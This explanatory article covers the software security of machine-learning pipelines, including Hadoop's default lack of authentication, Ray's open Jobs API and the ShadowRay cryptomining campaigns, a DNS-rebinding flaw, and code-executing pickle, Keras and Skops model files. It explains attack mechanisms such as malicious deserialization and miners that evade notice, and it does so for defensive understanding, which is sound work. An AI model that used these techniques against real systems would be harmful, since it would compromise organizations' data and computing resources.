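# The software security of machine-learning systems: bugs, access control and usage rights in training and serving

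## How a machine-learning system is built from ordinary software

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The result is a model, which consists of a structure of calculations and the numbers, or weights, that the program learned. Organizations use models to filter spam, answer questions and judge loan applications. A model needs other programs to collect its data, run its training, store it and pass its outputs to whoever requested them. These programs are databases, web servers, job schedulers and scripts, much like those that run a payroll system or an online shop, and people can break into them in much the same ways. The software security of machine-learning systems is the study of these break-ins and how to prevent them.

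The model is a small part of a machine-learning system. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, wrote from their experience at Google that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code. The rest is "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. The 5% figure was a rough, unmeasured estimate, but *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a review of later studies, also finds that data, integration and daily operation cause more of the difficulty of deploying a model than the modeling does.

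### A lender's model, from records to decision

For example, a hypothetical lender takes loan applications on its website and uses a model to estimate the chance that each applicant will fail to repay. It approves the loan if the estimate is below 8% and refuses it otherwise. This design is common. Feast's *Real-time credit scoring on AWS*, a tutorial for an open-source tool that manages model inputs, builds a loan-approval system on Amazon's cloud that answers an applicant within 100 milliseconds.

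The lender's raw records are application forms, repayment histories and credit bureau files. It keeps them in object storage, a service that holds files of any kind under unique names. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes such storage as the backbone of an AI data center and notes that it supports only two basic operations, putting an object in and getting it out. A data warehouse, a database for very large queries, reads the files. Scheduled scripts then join them into a table with one row per past loan. Each row gives the borrower's income, debts and missed payments, and whether the loan was repaid.

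That table goes to the training cluster, a group of networked machines that work on large jobs together. The lender's newest model is a neural network that reads years of account transactions, so the machines have GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A scheduler decides which job runs on which machine. Guo and Tomlinson name two: Slurm, which is common in scientific computing, and Kubernetes, which manages containers (bundles of a program with everything it needs to run). Within the job, a Python script calls a library such as PyTorch to train the model.

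The lender's data scientists train dozens of variants before choosing one. An experiment-tracking server, essentially a website with a database behind it, records the settings, test scores and output files of each run. The chosen variant goes into the model registry, a store of trained versions that records which one is in production. Guo and Tomlinson warn that weak controls at this step can let an incorrect or unapproved model into production by accident.

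An inference server loads the production version of the model and uses it to answer requests. When an applicant presses "submit", the website sends the application through a gateway, a program that receives requests and routes them to the right machine. A fast database supplies what the lender already knows about the applicant. The inference server returns an estimate, say 0.11. A small decision program compares the estimate with the threshold, 0.08, which it reads from a configuration file. Because the estimate is above the threshold, the website shows a refusal, and an email follows.

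The steps up to the stored model make up the training pipeline, and the steps after it make up serving. An attacker can gain something at each step.

| Step | Ordinary software | An attacker could read | An attacker could change | An attacker could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Object storage, data warehouse | Incomes, debts and addresses of applicants | Repayment outcomes that the next model will learn from | Access to the records, by deleting or encrypting them |
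| Data preparation | Scheduled scripts, database queries | Passwords left in scripts | The formula for an input, such as debt relative to income | The nightly run, so that the data go stale |
| Training cluster | Slurm or Kubernetes, containers, PyTorch | Training data and cloud keys inside running jobs | Training code, or the weights themselves | Training, by filling the machines with other jobs |
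| Experiment tracking | Website, database | Settings, scores, locations of files | Test scores, so that a worse model wins | Any attempt to repeat an earlier run |
| Model registry | Database, file store | Model weights | Which version is in production | A return to an older version, by deleting it |
| Inference server | Web server, gateway, fast database | Applications as they arrive | Estimates, or the inputs behind them | All decisions, by crashing or flooding the server |
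| Decision | Configuration file, website, email | Who got a refusal | The approval threshold | Notices to applicants |

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

The last three columns concern three standard security properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can read it. Integrity means that data and programs stay correct and that only people entitled to change them can do so. Availability means that the system works when people need it.

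A loss of availability is obvious because applicants complain, but stolen records may surface only months later. Integrity is arguably the hardest of the three to monitor in a system like the lender's, since a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one. Errors can also spread to other systems. Sculley and colleagues describe "undeclared consumers": where nobody controls access to a model's outputs, other teams start using them in their own programs without telling the model's owners. If the lender's marketing department has been reading risk estimates out of a log file, a corrupted estimate affects its mailings too.

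A fault in the code around a model can make its output wrong even when the model hasn't changed. On March 17, 2022, Equifax, one of the largest US credit bureaus, changed some code on the server that runs its scoring models. The US consumer finance regulator described the consequences in an order against the company (CFPB, 2025). Inputs that depended on dates, such as whether a person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card, were now calculated from a fixed date instead of the current one. The server fed these wrong inputs to the unaltered scoring formulas, and Equifax sold the resulting scores until April 8. By the company's analysis, more than 600,000 people scored at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 lost 25 points or more. The regulator found that Equifax had put "test code" into a live system, and that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms.

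Nobody broke in, so the case doesn't show how often attackers tamper with scores. But an intruder with permission to change code on that server could have deliberately changed just as many scores.

### The vocabulary of flaws and access

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. The definition in the CVE Program's *Terminology* also requires that exploiting the flaw damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of some component. The CVE Program is an international effort to catalog known vulnerabilities. Each entry, or CVE, has an identifying number, so that the maker of a package, the lender that runs it and the firm that scans the lender's machines can be sure they mean the same flaw. The catalog covers flaws in products that many people use. If the lender leaves its own storage open to the public, that is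 also a serious vulnerability, but it will not have a CVE.

Many CVEs come with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Scores from 7.0 count as high and scores from 9.0 as critical. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US government's vulnerability database, states that the score "is not a measure of risk". The base score describes the flaw and does not account for where a particular company has deployed the software. As of 2024, the database's analysts also assumed the worst where a vendor withheld details, so a flaw with no published details received a 10.0.

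The distinction matters more as the number of CVEs grows. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites a tracker that counted 97,664 CVEs for 2026 by the morning of November 14, against 48,150 in all of 2025. According to the security firm VulnCheck, attackers exploit about 1.4% of CVEs. For the lender, a flaw scored 7.5 in an internet-facing tracking server may well deserve attention before one scored 9.8 on a machine that only two administrators can reach.

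Defenders tend to worry most about flaws that allow remote code execution, which means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine, over a network or through a file. The attacker can then do anything the flawed program could do on that machine, so they don't need separate flaws to read, change or stop things. They may get in through a scheduler on the training cluster that accepts commands from any machine on its network, or through a model file in the registry that runs code when a program loads it.

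A system should make two checks before it carries out a request. Authentication establishes who or what is making the request, for instance by a password or a cryptographic key. Authorization determines whether that caller may perform the action. A data scientist who logs in to the registry has been authenticated, but the registry should still check whether she is authorized to mark a model as the production version. Letting every logged-in user do this is poor authorization.

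Most of the callers in the lender's pipeline are programs, though, with nobody there to type a password. Each program therefore runs under a service account, which is an identity for a program instead of a person. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a design for a loan-approval system whose first step is to create these identities, which Amazon calls "roles", along with policies that let the data warehouse read the object storage it needs for its data. An attacker who takes over a program also gets its service account, so the permissions that the lender granted for convenience determine how far a break-in can spread.

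### A crafted application and an edited threshold

An applicant with an estimated risk of 11% who wants the loan anyway could target the model. By sending trial applications and watching the answers, the applicant might discover that moving a debt between accounts, or describing a job differently, lowers the estimate to 7%. Guo and Tomlinson call such repeated probing a black-box attack, because the attacker doesn't need to know how the model works internally. The weakness is in what the model learned, since every program in the chain has worked as its makers intended. Remedies include retraining the model, checking applicants' statements more carefully, and limiting repeated applications. The attacker gains one loan, or a batch of similar ones if the trick keeps working.

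The other approach is to open the configuration file and change 0.08 to 0.80. The weights stay the same, and any test of the model gives the same result as before, but the lender approves almost everyone until somebody notices. The attacker needs no knowledge of machine learning, only the ability to write to the file. The defenses are also ordinary: file permissions, a second person's review of each change, and a log of who made it.

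Configuration files often get less care than they need. Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers often set decision thresholds by hand and may treat configuration as an afterthought, although a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of conventional code. They were concerned with honest mistakes, and recommended that configuration changes go through full code review. The same review would also catch many malicious edits.

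The software security of machine-learning systems deals with the edited threshold. It leaves the crafted application, jailbreaks and prompt injection to research on the models themselves. In jailbreaks and prompt injection, an attacker's text gets a language model to break its rules or follow planted instructions. Researchers who study models tend to make the same division. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes general web, cloud and identity flaws only where a language model changes the path or the impact of an attack. NIST's (2026) outline of security controls for predictive AI, the kind the lender uses, assumes in places that an organization already has the basic controls in its underlying IT system. This division is sensible as long as someone checks that the basic controls are in place.

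Some attacks involve both the model and the software around it. An intruder who breaks into the lender's storage and rewrites repayment records is using a software flaw to make the model learn from false data. The break-in is a matter of software security even though the damage appears in the model's decisions. Guo and Tomlinson also describe attackers who flood a service with inputs that take unusually long to process, which exploits both the amount of computation the model needs and the server's lack of limits.

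### Why the inheritance is strong

Machine-learning systems differ from other software, such as a payroll system, partly in how much their builders reuse. The lender's engineers wrote their own scripts, but not PyTorch or the packages it depends on, and they may well start from a model that a stranger trained and posted on a sharing site. Siddiq, Romel and Sekerak (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, studied how developers load models from five such sites and found widespread reliance on unsafe defaults. Flaws in shared code also spread to the systems built on it. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) examined vulnerabilities in machine-learning repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub and classed most of them as software or network flaws. Three quarters of the repositories were libraries,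 toolkits and other projects for building further systems.

The tools also come from a setting with fewer threats. Guo and Tomlinson trace the design of AI data centers to the high-performance clusters that scientists use for simulations, where users enter through an access zone that checks who they are. Software written for the inside of such a network could leave identity checks to the entrance, which was reasonable when everyone inside was a colleague. The lender's machines, however, take in data from outside companies and answer requests that originate with the general public. Guo and Tomlinson judge that an AI data center's access zone carries far more responsibility and faces greater threats than its scientific predecessor.

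The lender's cluster also contains more to steal: the financial histories of past borrowers, the model weights the lender paid to produce, and expensive GPUs that an intruder could use to run their own jobs. These are all on one network, so a single flaw may be enough to expose everything.

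## Cluster software that trusts everyone on its network

Sharing a network would be less risky if every program on it checked who was connecting. Much of the software that runs large computing jobs doesn't do this by default, because its developers relied on the firewall instead. Hadoop, an open-source system from the "Big Data" years of the late 2000s and 2010s, still works this way unless administrators turn on its thorough authentication checks.

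### Hadoop without a login

Hadoop stores and processes datasets that are too big for one machine. Its file system, HDFS, splits files into blocks and spreads them over many computers. Its scheduler, YARN, runs programs on those same computers. A lender that built its records system in the early 2010s may well keep its repayment histories in Hadoop and prepare its training tables there.

Apache Hadoop's authentication setting defaults to "simple", which the official manual page, *Hadoop in Secure Mode*, defines as "No authentication". According to the page, administrators who keep this default must restrict all network access to shut attackers out. Callers still give a user name, but as Loughran writes in *Hadoop and Kerberos*, the services trust all callers to be who they say they are. An intruder who gives the name of the file system's administrator can read, change or delete any file.

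YARN poses a further danger because it exists to run programs that users send. Each request to its resource manager, the server that accepts new work, includes the command that starts the program. The resource manager finds a machine with enough free memory and processors to run it. If the cluster has no authentication, a stranger who can reach the resource manager can submit an application that only downloads and starts a cryptocurrency miner. YARN handles this command like any other job, so there is no programming error to patch.

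### Logging in with Kerberos

Hadoop's alternative, "secure mode", requires all users and Hadoop services to prove their identity through Kerberos, an authentication system developed at MIT in the 1980s. Kerberos relies on a central server, the key distribution center, which shares a secret key with each user and each service. A user's key comes from their password, while a service's key is stored in a file called a keytab on the machine where the service runs.

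Suppose a data scientist at the lender wants to build a training table overnight. She first runs the login command `kinit` and types her password. The center replies with a ticket-granting ticket, proof that she has logged in, and a temporary key that only someone with her password can unlock. The password never crosses the network. The ticket usually expires within a day.

To read files, she next has to contact the NameNode, the HDFS server that records where each block is. Her software sends the ticket-granting ticket to the center and requests a service ticket for the NameNode. The center encrypts this new ticket with the NameNode's key, so she can deliver it but can't alter it. The NameNode decrypts it with the key in its keytab and finds her name inside. Her software also has to encrypt the current time with a temporary key that belongs to the ticket, so an eavesdropper who copies the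 ticket without that key can't use it.

The job itself may run as hundreds of tasks on hundreds of machines while she sleeps. Copying her login to all of them would be dangerous, and having each task contact the center could overload it. So before the job starts, her software requests a delegation token from the NameNode, a short statement that whoever holds it may act for her, with a signature that only the NameNode can produce. YARN hands the token to each task, and the tasks present it when they open files. By default, the token expires after a day unless YARN renews it, and it can't be renewed past seven days. Anyone who steals it can use her access to HDFS until it expires but doesn't get her password.

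Kerberos verifies a user's identity, and Hadoop controls what that user may do. HDFS has permissions on files and directories, and YARN can restrict its job queues to particular users and groups. Encryption is configured separately, and by default a cluster in secure mode authenticates its callers but sends their data over the network unencrypted.

Secure mode takes a lot of work to set up, which probably explains why many administrators have put it off. Every service on every machine needs its own Kerberos identity and keytab, and the services can't authenticate each other unless host names resolve correctly in both directions. In his notes for other Hadoop developers, Loughran compares Kerberos to the forbidden knowledge in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories and calls it "an uncontrolled force of suffering and devastation", though he still regards it as important.

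### Ray's job interface

Ray is a newer open-source framework that spreads a Python program over many machines. Engineers use it to train and serve models, and its developer, Anyscale, names Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among Ray's users. One machine in a Ray cluster, the head node, runs a dashboard, a website for monitoring the cluster. It also runs the Jobs API, an interface through which other programs submit work. A job is mainly a command, such as the one that starts the lender's training script, and Ray runs it on the cluster.

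Ray had no login until late 2025. Its Jobs API exists to run code, so anyone who could reach it over a network could execute code remotely. Researchers reported this and four other flaws to Anyscale, Ray's developer, in late 2023. According to VentureBeat, Anyscale quickly dealt with the other four but disputed this one, calling it "an expected behavior and a product feature". The CVE catalog lists it as CVE-2023-48022, with a note that the developer disagrees.

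### ShadowRay

By then attackers were already using it. In March 2024 the Israeli firm Oligo Security described a campaign it named ShadowRay. Its researchers found thousands of compromised servers, according to The Record's *Thousands of companies using Ray framework exposed to cyberattacks, researchers say*. The victims included medical companies, video analytics firms and universities, and some had been compromised for at least seven months. The servers exposed database passwords, tokens for the payment service Stripe that could have let a thief drain accounts, and tokens for reading a company's Slack messages. Attackers were also mining cryptocurrency on hundreds of GPU clusters. Oligo estimated that the compromised machines and computing power were worth nearly a billion dollars.

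A different group attacked the same interface in a campaign that Oligo caught in early November 2025 and that may have begun in September 2024 (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025, *ShadowRay 2.0*). To find targets, the attackers sent a harmless test job to large numbers of Ray addresses. Any server that ran the job contacted a web address the attackers were watching, which showed them that the server was open. They then sent damaging jobs to those servers.

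The attackers then spread easily through each cluster, because Ray lets a programmer assign a task to a particular machine. They used this to list every machine in the cluster and run their program on each one. Compromised clusters also searched the internet for other open Ray dashboards and attacked them, so the campaign worked partly like a worm, a program that copies itself from victim to victim.

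Most of the profit seems to have come from mining cryptocurrency. The attackers' code checked how many processors and GPUs a cluster had and requested about 60% of them, so the owner's jobs kept running and the theft was harder to notice. It gave the miner the name of an ordinary system process. On some machines the miner was using GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. The code also shut down rival gangs' miners. One cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent at normal cloud prices.

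The evidence of data theft is less uniform. Lumelsky and Elbaz state that the attackers found and took passwords for a company's production database. They also saw cloud keys, proprietary models and, on one shared drive, a 240-gigabyte archive of source code, models and datasets. They write that attackers "could steal" the models, which claims only that theft was possible. Such a break-in would give an attacker the lender's model weights and its borrowers' records, but the published evidence doesn't show how often attackers have copied such data.

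Taking down the attackers' accounts achieved little. Compromised machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a page on GitLab, a site where programmers share code. GitLab removed the page on November 5, and the attackers moved to GitHub, a rival site, on November 10. GitHub blocked them on November 17, but they had a new account within two hours.

### Counting open servers

Lumelsky and Elbaz also write that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Their world map of Ray dashboards comes from Shodan, a search engine that contacts internet addresses and records the replies. A count like this is best read as the number of addresses where something that looks like Ray answered. It is not a count of hacked systems, though people tend to repeat it as one.

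Lumelsky and Elbaz acknowledge that some of those addresses belong to honeypots, decoy machines that researchers set up to attract attackers. They confirmed only "a portion" of the rest as vulnerable or compromised, and one company may own many of the addresses. The growth figure is even less reliable. The caption to their map gives more than 200,000 servers and calls this a tenfold increase, which implies about 20,000 earlier, not a few thousand. Oligo sells software that detects such attacks, so it has some interest in large numbers. The researchers did watch attackers at work inside real clusters, so the problem exists, but 230,000 is not a reliable estimate of the number of victims.

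A scan from September 2026 covered AI software more broadly. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, or addresses where AI software answers requests. Only 2% had an HTTP login, in which a web server demands credentials before it sends anything else. The total is less than a sixth of Oligo's figure for Ray alone. The two firms probably counted different things, although the number of open servers may have fallen in the ten months between the counts.

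The 2% is a share of only the servers that scanners can see from the public internet. Servers behind a firewall are invisible to them, so the sample mostly leaves out careful operators. Some of the other 98% may ask for a password or key later, inside the application, and some may be honeypots. The scan therefore supports the conclusion that AI software visible from the internet usually doesn't require a login to connect, but not that 98% of AI servers are open to anyone.

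Part of the reason is that developers of other AI tools have made the same choice as Anyscale. Ollama is a popular program for running language models on one's own computer. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) traces the requests for Ollama to add a login. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for one. Ollama's founder turned it down and recommended running Ollama behind a proxy, a separate program that checks callers. The project also turned down the requests and code that followed in early 2025. LeakIX concedes that the proxy method works. An open Ollama server is also less dangerous than an open Ray cluster, because its interface is meant for answering questions with a model, not for running arbitrary commands. Still, a stranger who finds one can use the model for free, and SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* points out that such servers lack the central monitoring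 for abuse that commercial AI services have.

### Anyscale's case for isolated networks

Anyscale responded to ShadowRay by saying that Ray "is not intended for use outside of a strictly controlled network environment". This defense has considerable merit. Ray's purpose is to run code that users submit, so that ability can't be removed. Hadoop's developers also assumed a controlled network and said so in their manual. According to Oligo, the attackers in both ShadowRay campaigns got in through dashboards that somebody had exposed to the internet, against Anyscale's advice. A correctly configured firewall would have kept them out.

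But the answer was wrong about what users would do. An engineer who wants to see the dashboard from home can change one setting to make it accept connections from anywhere, and it works immediately without a password. Oligo found thousands of compromised servers in the first campaign, so such mistakes were not rare.

The dispute also did harm. Anyscale was right to call the behavior a feature, but because it maintained that there was no flaw, several vulnerability databases left ShadowRay out, and security teams that relied on them had no warning. Teams that did hear of it had no corrected version to install.

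Even on an isolated network, every host and service inside the boundary is "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster", according to Saglam (2026) in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, published by Anyscale. At the lender, that would include the gateway that takes requests from the public website, the scripts that load files from credit bureaus, and any laptop on the office network. An attacker who takes over any one of them can run code on the training cluster. Saglam advises drawing the boundary as tightly as the work allows and treating isolation and authentication as complementary, which is a considerable retreat from the position of 2024.

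### A web page that reaches a private cluster

Saglam was writing about a flaw that lets an attacker past the boundary even when the firewall is configured correctly. Suppose a developer at the lender runs Ray on her laptop to try out a training script. Only programs on the laptop can connect to it, but her web browser is one of them.

The same-origin policy in browsers normally prevents a web page from exploiting this. It lets a page's scripts exchange data freely only with the page's own origin, meaning the same protocol, host name and port (the number that directs a connection to one program on a machine). A script from an unfamiliar website therefore can't exchange data freely with Ray. But the policy relies on host names, and the owner of a name decides which machine it points to through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into network addresses.

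DNS rebinding exploits this. The attacker serves a page from a host name they own, on the port that Ray's dashboard uses. Once the page has loaded, they change the DNS record to point the name to 127.0.0.1, the address that every computer uses for itself. The page's script then sends a request to the same name and port, so the browser allows it. The request reaches the developer's copy of Ray, which runs any job the request contains.

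Ray's developers had tried to prevent this by rejecting jobs from any program whose User-Agent, the line in a request that gives a browser's name and version, began with "Mozilla", as it does in all common browsers. OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025), the public advisory on the flaw, quotes a comment in Ray's code that describes the check as "very weak" but hard for a browser to bypass. However, the web standard for such requests allows a script to change the User-Agent to anything. Firefox and Safari follow the standard, but a bug in Chrome prevents scripts from making this change, which protected Chrome users.

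The flaw, CVE-2025-62593, has a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The victim only has to visit a malicious page, or an ordinary page with a malicious advertisement, while Ray is running. The victim must be using an affected browser, and according to OSV, the rebinding may take several attempts. The same trick also works against Ray on other machines. If the attacker points the name to an address inside the company's private network, the developer's browser will deliver the job to a shared cluster there. The firewall doesn't block the connection because it comes from a trusted laptop inside the network.

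Anyscale fixed the flaw in Ray 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025, by replacing the "Mozilla" test with proper checks on where a browser's request comes from. On August 17, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of those that attackers are known to be using. The catalog doesn't record how many attacks have occurred. CISA gave federal civilian agencies until August 20 to patch Ray or stop running it, which The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* describes as one of the tightest deadlines the agency issues. It set the deadline under a directive that allows a three-day limit for especially risky flaws. CISA (2026) had cited the same directive in June for a missing login in Splunk Enterprise, a widely used program for searching log files, so unauthenticated interfaces are not unique to AI software. Anyone already running Ray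 2.52.0 or later was protected from this flaw.

### Ray's token login

Version 2.52.0 also gave Ray its first login. A user can generate a token (a long secret string) and copy it to every machine in the cluster. Ray then rejects any request that doesn't include the token. This would also have stopped the rebinding attack, since a script on a malicious page can't read or guess the token.

Ray's login was off by default, and that setting has its own CVE. NVD's *CVE-2025-34351 Detail* classes it as an insecure default because a remote attacker could still submit jobs to a newly installed cluster. The login was still optional when Saglam wrote in August 2026. Ray's documentation describes two later steps toward making it standard.

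| Ray version | Cluster on one machine | Cluster of several machines |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2.52 | No login available | No login available |
| From 2.52 | Off unless the user turns it on | Off unless the user turns it on |
| From 2.59 | On when a Python script starts the cluster; on when a user starts it by command only if a token already exists | Off unless the user sets up a token |
| From 2.61 | On unless the user turns it off | On unless the user turns it off |

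The change in 2.61 matters most for the clusters that ShadowRay attacked. Under 2.59, if an engineer starts a head node by command without first making a token, Ray gives a warning but starts the cluster without a login. Under 2.61, the head node does not start, according to the development version of Ray's documentation. An engineer can still turn the login off, and the head node then logs a warning that anyone who can reach its ports can run code on it. Clusters on older versions stay as open as they were until someone upgrades them, and machine-learning teams often pin old versions so that their results don't change.

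A Ray token gives much less control than Kerberos does. All users and machines in a cluster share one token, so Ray can check that a caller has the token but can't identify the person. The lender can't use it to let data scientists submit jobs while limiting auditors to viewing the dashboard. The token never expires, and by default Ray stores it in an unencrypted file. Unless the administrator adds encryption, Ray also sends it over the network in readable form, where an eavesdropper can copy it. Some communication between programs on the same machine needs no token, because Anyscale considers that setting trusted. If an employee with the token leaves on bad terms, the lender has to stop the cluster, restart it with a new token, and distribute that token to every machine and every remaining user.

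## Model files that run code when they are loaded

A login keeps strangers from submitting jobs to the lender's cluster, but a data scientist with a valid token can still run a stranger's code there without knowing it. She might download a model from Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, to adapt it to the lender's transaction data. Some model files can run commands with her permissions as soon as a program loads them.

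### How pickle rebuilds an object

Inside a running program, a model is a set of linked Python objects: layers, settings, and the tensors (arrays of numbers) that hold the weights. Saving the model turns these objects into a sequence of bytes, and deserialization rebuilds the objects from the bytes. Python's built-in format for this is pickle.

A pickle file contains instructions for making the objects, and a small interpreter inside Python carries them out in order. Most are harmless and only put a number or a piece of text on a stack (a temporary pile of values) or collect values into a list. Two are dangerous. One takes the names of a module and a function or class in it, imports the module, and puts that function or class on the stack. The other takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function, and puts the result back.

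Pickle can't come with instructions for rebuilding every kind of object, because programmers define their own. A class can therefore use a method named `__reduce__` to supply a function and arguments that will recreate its object. For a PyTorch tensor, the function is one of PyTorch's own rebuilding routines, and the arguments include the tensor's shape.

Pickle doesn't check that the function named in a file is meant for rebuilding objects. The file's author could name the standard Python function that passes commands to the operating system, and pickle would call that too. The command runs while the file is loading, so checking the finished object afterwards is too late. The remaining instructions can still build a working model, so the data scientist has no reason to suspect anything.

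Python's *pickle.rst*, the source text of the official manual page, warns that the pickle module "is not secure". By contrast, reading untrusted JSON (a common text format for data) does not in itself let an attacker run code, according to the published page, Python's *pickle*.

Machine-learning developers still use pickle widely because it can save almost any Python object. *PickleBall* (2025), a study of safer loading, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face used it. Monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025, according to a count cited in *PickleFuzzer* (2026). Programs also send pickled objects to each other over networks, which causes a separate set of flaws in inference servers.

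### PyTorch's restricted loader

One remedy is to keep pickle but restrict which functions and classes a file can name. Python's *Subclassing Unpicklers*, a manual page for an early version of the language, already describes how a programmer can replace pickle's lookup step with one that rejects unwanted classes. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting does much the same.

PyTorch saves a model as a ZIP archive containing a pickle file that describes the tensors, along with separate files that hold their raw numbers. The official guide, *Serialization semantics*, recommends saving only the "state dict", a table that matches each parameter's name to its tensor. To use such a file, a program builds the model's structure from its own code and then copies in the saved weights.

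When `weights_only` is on, PyTorch reads the pickle with its own restricted interpreter, which can't import anything. The interpreter looks up each name in a fixed list of tensor types, functions that rebuild tensors, and a few basic containers. If the file names anything else, PyTorch raises an error. `weights_only` has been on by default since version 2.6.

Restrictive loading also rejects some harmless files. According to the error message, the user can either add the missing class to the allowed list or turn off `weights_only`, which "will likely succeed" but can run arbitrary code. An engineer with a deadline may well turn it off. In *PickleBall*'s data, restrictive loading rejected 15% of the popular pickle models. The study's own tool reads each machine-learning library's source code to work out which functions its models need. The tool rejected all the malicious models in the study's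 dataset but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones, so it can't yet fully replace ordinary loading.

The restricted loader has also had flaws. In every version up to 2.5.1, a crafted file could run code despite `weights_only=True`, according to BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch framework*. Version 2.6.0 fixed this. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) describes another flaw, with a severity score of 8.8. The loader applied an instruction meant for dictionaries to other kinds of object, and it didn't check that a tensor's declared size matched the data in the archive. A malicious file could use these gaps to corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run code. PyTorch's developers fixed this flaw in version 2.10.0, but according to their guide, memory corruption may still be possible and `weights_only=True` doesn't prevent denial-of-service attacks.

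### Formats without pickle

Other developers have replaced pickle. Keras, a library for building neural networks, saves a model as a ZIP archive with a JSON file that lists its layers. A model can also include "Lambda" layers, which wrap any Python function its author wrote, and the archive can contain that function's compiled code. The `safe_mode` setting, on by default, blocks such code.

Skops does a similar job for scikit-learn, a library for simpler models such as regressions and decision trees. It also stores the model's structure as JSON. Before loading a file, the user uses Skops to list the types in it that aren't trusted by default. The user then reviews the list, and the load fails unless they approve those types.

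ONNX, a format that many libraries can read, stores a model as its weights and a graph of operations from a limited set. An ONNX file can't refer to an arbitrary Python function, although external libraries can add operations. Many scikit-learn models have no ONNX converter, and the format is better suited to running a model than to training it further.

Safetensors, which Hugging Face designed, has the narrowest scope. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes a file as a JSON header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes the tensors, followed by the raw numbers. The file contains no executable code. Safetensors is now the default format on Hugging Face. PyTorch's security policy, *SECURITY.md*, rates it as the safest option but the most restricted in what it supports.

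| Option | Stores | Forbids | Leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch with `weights_only=True` | Weights | Functions and classes that are not on a fixed list | Code for the model's structure; any additions to the list |
| Keras with `safe_mode=True` | Structure, weights and training settings | Python code inside Lambda layers | Approval of custom layers |
| Skops | A whole scikit-learn model | Types that are neither on its trusted list nor approved by the user | Review of unfamiliar types |
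| ONNX | Calculation graph and weights | Operations outside a limited set | Conversion; the original model, for further training |
| Safetensors | Weights | Everything except tensors and their descriptions | Code for the model's structure |

Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a security audit, found that even safetensors needed correction because the library didn't properly check the header against the size of the data. An attacker could append other content and produce a file that was valid in two formats. Two programs could then read the same file as different models, so the lender might test one and deploy the other. The flaw threatened integrity but didn't let a file run code.

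### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

Keras and Skops are convenient because they can restore a whole model from one file. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025, for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy), Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues tested both libraries' protections against malicious files. They read the source code by hand and assumed an attacker who can supply a file but can't change the victim's settings. They found six new vulnerabilities, three in each library, that all let a file run arbitrary code. Before this work, Keras's safe mode had no registered CVEs and Skops had only one.

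The first Keras flaw gave JSON model files the same problem as pickle files. The JSON file lists each layer by its module and class name, and Keras imported whatever the file named. If the name belonged to an ordinary function instead of a layer, Keras made no further checks. An attacker could therefore replace a layer's name with that of a Python function that starts other programs, and supply a command as its input. Keras 3.9 limited imports to a short list of trusted modules, most of them its own.

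The second flaw bypassed that fix by using only Keras's own functions. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of containing code. The researchers' file used this to call an internal Keras function that changes global settings and to turn safe mode off. Another internal function could then load a second model without protection. Keras now accepts only objects of types it is designed to save, and blocks several internal functions by name.

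The third was simple. Keras still reads an older format, HDF5, which can also contain Lambda code. A user could load such a file with `safe_mode=True`, but Keras never passed the setting to its HDF5 reader, so the Lambda code ran without warning.

Google's security team, which coordinates reports about Keras, marked the third flaw "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It told the researchers that it no longer considered safe mode reliable enough to be a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code," the team wrote. It added that the Keras team might disagree. The Keras team fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3 by applying safe mode to HDF5 files as well. Google's advice is better for users to follow, because the researchers got around the first fix so quickly, but the Keras team was right to close such an easy route.

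Two of the Skops flaws meant that even a careful user could approve what looked like part of a scikit-learn model while Skops ran something else. In the first, Skops mishandled instructions in a file to fetch a method from an object. It checked the object's stated type but not the name of the item to fetch. By chaining several fetches, a file could start from a harmless scikit-learn object and reach Python's built-in functions for running code. In the second, Skops checked a module name and a function name together, then ignored the module name and took the function from Python's `operator` module. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws.

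The last flaw was in a Skops feature that writes a description page for a model. If the model file wasn't a ZIP archive, Skops silently switched to joblib, a pickle-based loader, even if the file's name ended in `.skops`. Since version 0.13.0, the user has to explicitly allow the switch to joblib.

These results are consistent with the Python manual's point about JSON. Reading JSON is harmless, but Keras and Skops then use its contents to decide which functions to import and call. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the more a format can express, the more its loader has to check. By that reasoning, ONNX and safetensors should be safer, though the researchers didn't look for flaws in either.

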